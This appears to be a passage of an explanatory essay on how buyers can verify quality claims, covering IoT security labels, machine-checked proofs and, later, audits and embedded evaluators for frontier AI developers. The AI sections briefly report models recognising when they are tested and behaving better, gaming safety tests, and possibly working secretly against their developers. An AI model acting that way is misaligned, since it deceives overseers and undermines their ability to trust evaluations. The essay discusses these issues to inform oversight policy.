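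In the main comparison, 50 participants considered three smart speakers that were identical except for their labels. They would pay about $34 more for a speaker with the most protective label, and about $23 less for one with the least protective label, than for one with no security information. These differences are large for a $60 device, but the participants were a small online sample and had shown that they understood the labels.

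In another part of the study, with 130 participants, people recognised that logging in with a second proof of identity was safer than using a password alone. But they would not pay more for it, mainly because they expected it to be a nuisance.

### Why weak sellers stay silent

If honest sellers can cheaply prove their quality, buyers should conclude that a seller who offers no proof has a poor product. But 15 of the 50 smart-speaker buyers said they would assume an unlabelled device was much like the others on the market. A manufacturer with the worst practices would therefore lose about $23 a device by describing them honestly on a label, which a voluntary scheme does not require.

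The buyers' assumption is reasonable while labels are rare, because most good devices have no label either. It should weaken as more good manufacturers join. But Emami-Naeini and colleagues cite estimates of the cost of joining that range from $4,000 to as much as $700,000 for a large device company. Some small manufacturers of good products will stay out because of the cost, so a missing label won't be a reliable sign of a weak product. Emami-Naeini and colleagues concluded that governments should make labels compulsory.

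Even a compulsory label works only if buyers can tell when it reports poor security. In the British experiment, one label plainly showed that the device would get updates for only a short time and would share personal information with third parties. Participants were still more likely to choose a device with this label than one without any. Some may have taken the presence of a factual label as a good sign, or may not have known how long a device ought to receive updates. A grade G label, by contrast, lowered the amount participants would pay by £3 to £12.

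### The Cyber Trust Mark and the Cyber Resilience Act

The United States has chosen a voluntary label, but as of early December 2026 it has not yet appeared on products. The Biden administration announced the label, called the Cyber Trust Mark, in 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out its framework in 2024. According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026), the company due to develop the standards withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman had raised concerns about its ties to China. The FCC named a replacement, the ioXt Alliance, in April 2026 and now aims to have labels on products in 2027. It has not yet decided which protections a product must have or how laboratories will test for them.

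The FCC has also proposed that manufacturers renew their certification every three years, as *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reported. Public comments are due by 23 December. Baby monitors, home cameras and children's products might face more frequent checks. Renewal matters because a device that was secure when a laboratory tested it may not stay secure, and manufacturers have little reason to keep working on the device if its seal never expires.

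Manufacturers that use the mark will get no special protection from lawsuits. This could make the mark more informative, because a company that expects its product to fail has more to fear from a public claim about its security. The lack of protection could also put off careful companies, since no product is immune to attack.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is compulsory for hardware and software sold in the EU, from baby monitors to apps, and is coming into force in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification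 within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

These reports go to ENISA and national response teams, so they do not directly help a shopper compare two cameras. But they make it harder for manufacturers to keep attacks secret, and that secrecy was one reason reputation worked so poorly in security.

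The Act's final deadline is December 2027, according to the technology blog post *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026). The detailed standards are still being published. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported that ETSI, a European standards body, had begun the approval process for 17 of them in August. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first publication to 18 November.

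A signal separates good products from bad ones and leaves the choice to the buyer, whereas a compulsory minimum applies to every product on sale. Meeting the minimum therefore doesn't distinguish one product from another, and a manufacturer that does much better needs some other way to prove it. But a minimum works even if buyers never read a label, and it also covers protection that mostly benefits strangers, which even well-informed buyers would not pay for. It does depend on enforcement, because a manufacturer that expects nobody to check has the same reason to skimp as it would without the minimum.

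### Proofs that a buyer can check

A buyer who relies on a seal or a test report has to trust whoever issued it. A machine-checked proof requires much less trust. Someone writes down a precise property of a program, for example that it never reads memory outside the area set aside for it, and then writes a proof of that property in a language a computer can process. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step. The buyer can run the checker too, so it doesn't matter whether the person who wrote the proof was honest or who paid them.

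Such proofs have been rare because they are expensive. Verification is worth buying only if it costs less than the gain it makes possible, which was $30 a unit in the earlier example. Proofs about large programs have historically taken years of expert work, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The cost is easier to justify for a software library, a ready-made component that programmers build into their products, because one proof can benefit many products.

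If a bug makes the property false, the programmer has to fix it before the proof can succeed. This gives a proof an advantage over a certificate from a lenient laboratory, because a proof checker rejects any attempted proof of a false claim. The finished proof covers only the patched code, so it offers no assurance to someone still running the old version.

Each proof covers only the property that its author wrote down. For example, a proof that a library cannot cause a memory error in programs that run one task at a time, on inputs up to a set size, does not cover longer inputs or programs that run several tasks at once. A product could also handle memory correctly and still send the owner's password to the wrong person. A vendor could truthfully advertise a proof of some minor property, and a buyer who cannot read the formal statement would not know how little it covered. That buyer would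 still need an expert, but only to judge whether the vendor had proved the right thing.

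## AI safety claims that outsiders cannot check

A machine-checked proof needs a precise statement of what it proves, and AI developers' safety claims are seldom that precise. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too general for anyone to confirm or refute. Customers, insurers and governments have to rely on a developer's reports about itself, or on evaluators the developer agrees to let in.

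### What a developer can keep to itself

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply the lemons argument to the companies that build the most capable models. They warn of adverse selection, because responsible developers pay for safety work while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost. But the problem they describe is closer to hidden action, since the careful developer stays in the market but earns nothing extra for its care. They do not measure how often this happens.

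A published test result often leaves out the exact conditions of the test, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary customers have. Even an accurate evaluation can mislead if it covers the main product while the company uses a riskier model internally, or if the company later adds a tool or relaxes a filter. Outsiders also can learn little from a well-protected public service about whether a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards.

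Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits:

| Level | Typical work | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | A few weeks testing one system, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2** | Months of work with internal records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
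| **AAL-3** | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even over small training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at these two levels could catch a company that skimps on safety, but would probably miss one that sets out to deceive.

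Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. One audit can serve every customer, but its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want certificates to lapse when the system changes significantly.

### A lemons market in the laboratory

Better information helps only if buyers use it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this with 330 people, who judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each task had ten rounds. In each, participants could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent.

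The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw accuracy scores, which exposed two-thirds of the lemons. A group of 30 with nine lemons in its pool saw both the scores and a rating of each system's training data, which let them identify the one good system with certainty.

A system picked blindly would be right 67.5 per cent of the time with three lemons in the pool, 45 per cent with six and 22.5 per cent with nine. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 per cent of the time, so most people choosing blindly should have delegated only when there were three lemons.

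Participants delegated less to AI when the pool held more lemons, but they did not adjust nearly enough. Without disclosure, they relied on AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned little over 30 rounds. Across the groups with no scores and with accuracy scores, participants delegated about 60 per cent of decisions with three lemons in the pool and 33 per cent with nine.

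Accuracy scores did not change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. They added about 1.2 correct answers per ten rounds when there were three lemons and 0.8 when there were six. With nine, the gain was small and not statistically significant. People given full disclosure almost always avoided the lemons, yet they delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to a system they knew to be 90 per cent accurate. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust could explain this reluctance to delegate.

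The experiment tested accuracy, not safety. Participants learned at once whether each answer was right, and their mistakes affected only themselves, whereas a safety failure may stay hidden or hurt someone else. The lemons were also unusually bad, since tossing a coin would have done much better on these yes-or-no questions. Prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated, so no good seller could withdraw. The experiment therefore tested how buyers behave but not whether the market would collapse.

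### What developers do not know

Grigg's objection to the lemons model, that sellers of security may know no more than buyers, is especially strong for AI. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score may only mean that training taught the model to game the test.

Unlike a used car, a model can also recognise when it is being tested, and it may then behave better than it would in use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, among the reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported increased signs of evaluation awareness.

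A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and what they showed. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

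METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic was unsure whether they had, and its public report conveyed less of that doubt than its private one.

Few AI developers can be sure that their models are safer than average, so hidden action describes their situation better than Akerlof's mechanism, in which sellers know the quality of what they sell. Cotra argues that producing new evidence matters more for now than verifying the claims companies already make, because nobody knows enough about the risk.

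### Harm to people who bought nothing

Customers have their own reasons to want safe AI. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, told Fortune (2026) that large businesses might demand audits to make sure the models they buy work as promised. But much of the harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on people who never bought the model. Even fully informed customers would therefore pay too little to prevent it, as they would for antivirus software that protects strangers.

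In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law and AI noted that developers and users can divide liability by contract, but that this does not work for harm to third parties, who have no contract with either. Courts could give developers a reason to prevent such harm by making them pay for it. That remedy is weaker for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns.

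### Who should choose the auditor

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private bodies to check them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these bodies. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies do and can update their standards faster. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of the nonprofit Fathom, compares the checks to crash tests, which examine the product rather than whether its maker kept its word.

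The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five licensed verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire such verifiers, but it had not become law by early December.

The Institute objects that under these schemes the developer would usually choose and pay its verifier. Security laboratories paid by vendors had a reason to be lenient, even though the government could revoke their licences. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts and a public body to oversee auditors, like the one the United States has for financial audits. They accept that fixing the fee in advance is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

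The Institute would instead make liability insurance compulsory, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by underestimating it. It gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner has little reason to pay for that added protection. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood pays out less when fires don't spread, so it has more reason to encourage precautions.

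Insurers probably could not do this for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such things. Tech Policy Press reports that AIG and two other insurers have sought permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes. An insurer also has little reason to care about losses above the policy limit. If a policy covers $1 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, the insurer bears only 1 per cent of the loss.

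Compulsory insurance would therefore suit frequent, moderate harms better than catastrophes. An insurer would still need an auditor to inspect the developer, but the insurer could choose the auditor and would lose money if it chose a lenient one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have started to admit evaluators without waiting for either system. In October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

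Who pays the evaluator is still a problem. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies have business interests in common beyond the evaluations.

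An evaluator can depend on a developer in other ways. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was understaffed and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. Gyges also quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A nonprofit evaluator might hesitate to offend a developer that could end its access, even if no fee were involved.

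Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools. OpenAI has given each assessor a narrower subject. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed these projects but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

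Anthropic and OpenAI both allow evaluators to publish unfavourable findings, within limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information. METR may disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on what was removed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

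These limits matter because outsiders also need to judge the evaluators. Cotra argues that publishing the evidence helps outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Brinsa complained that the public got this conclusion without the evidence. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR is more independent.

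The auditors are due by the end of December. If all six companies have one, having an auditor cannot distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, so it fails Edelman's test, but the auditors' published findings could distinguish them. The auditors will start without a settled standard, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

### Promises and delays

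A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until the developer has to keep it, so careless developers can make one as easily as careful ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The organisers of a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision in November, while the Center for AI Safety campaign was gathering signatures. In their view, a company that abandons a demanding promise before it has to keep it was never bound by it.

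A careful company could honestly decide to drop a commitment to pause, because a pause by one developer may do little good if its rivals carry on. A company that cared only about appearances might have kept the promise on its website and quietly ignored it. Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment is therefore weak evidence about how careful it is, but stronger evidence that outsiders should not rely on promises a developer can withdraw on its own.

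A company that delays a model makes an immediate sacrifice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

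A delay works as a signal only if it also costs a careful developer less than a careless one. Suppose a six-week delay costs any developer $500 million in lost business, but a careful developer uses the time for safety work that saves it $300 million in later trouble. Its net cost is $200 million. If the public trust gained by delaying is worth $350 million, only the careful developer will delay, so outsiders can identify it. If the trust is worth $600 million, both will delay, and outsiders cannot tell them apart.

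Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public a month earlier, so a reputation for safety could have been unusually valuable at the time. But a delay could also worry investors, so the timing is inconclusive. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether training would otherwise have started on schedule, since the computers, for example, may not have been ready. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, so that step did not distinguish them.

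Evaluators inside Anthropic could check whether the six-week delay was real and what the staff did with the time. If they reported that the company had fixed specific weaknesses before training began, that would be better evidence of care than the delay itself.
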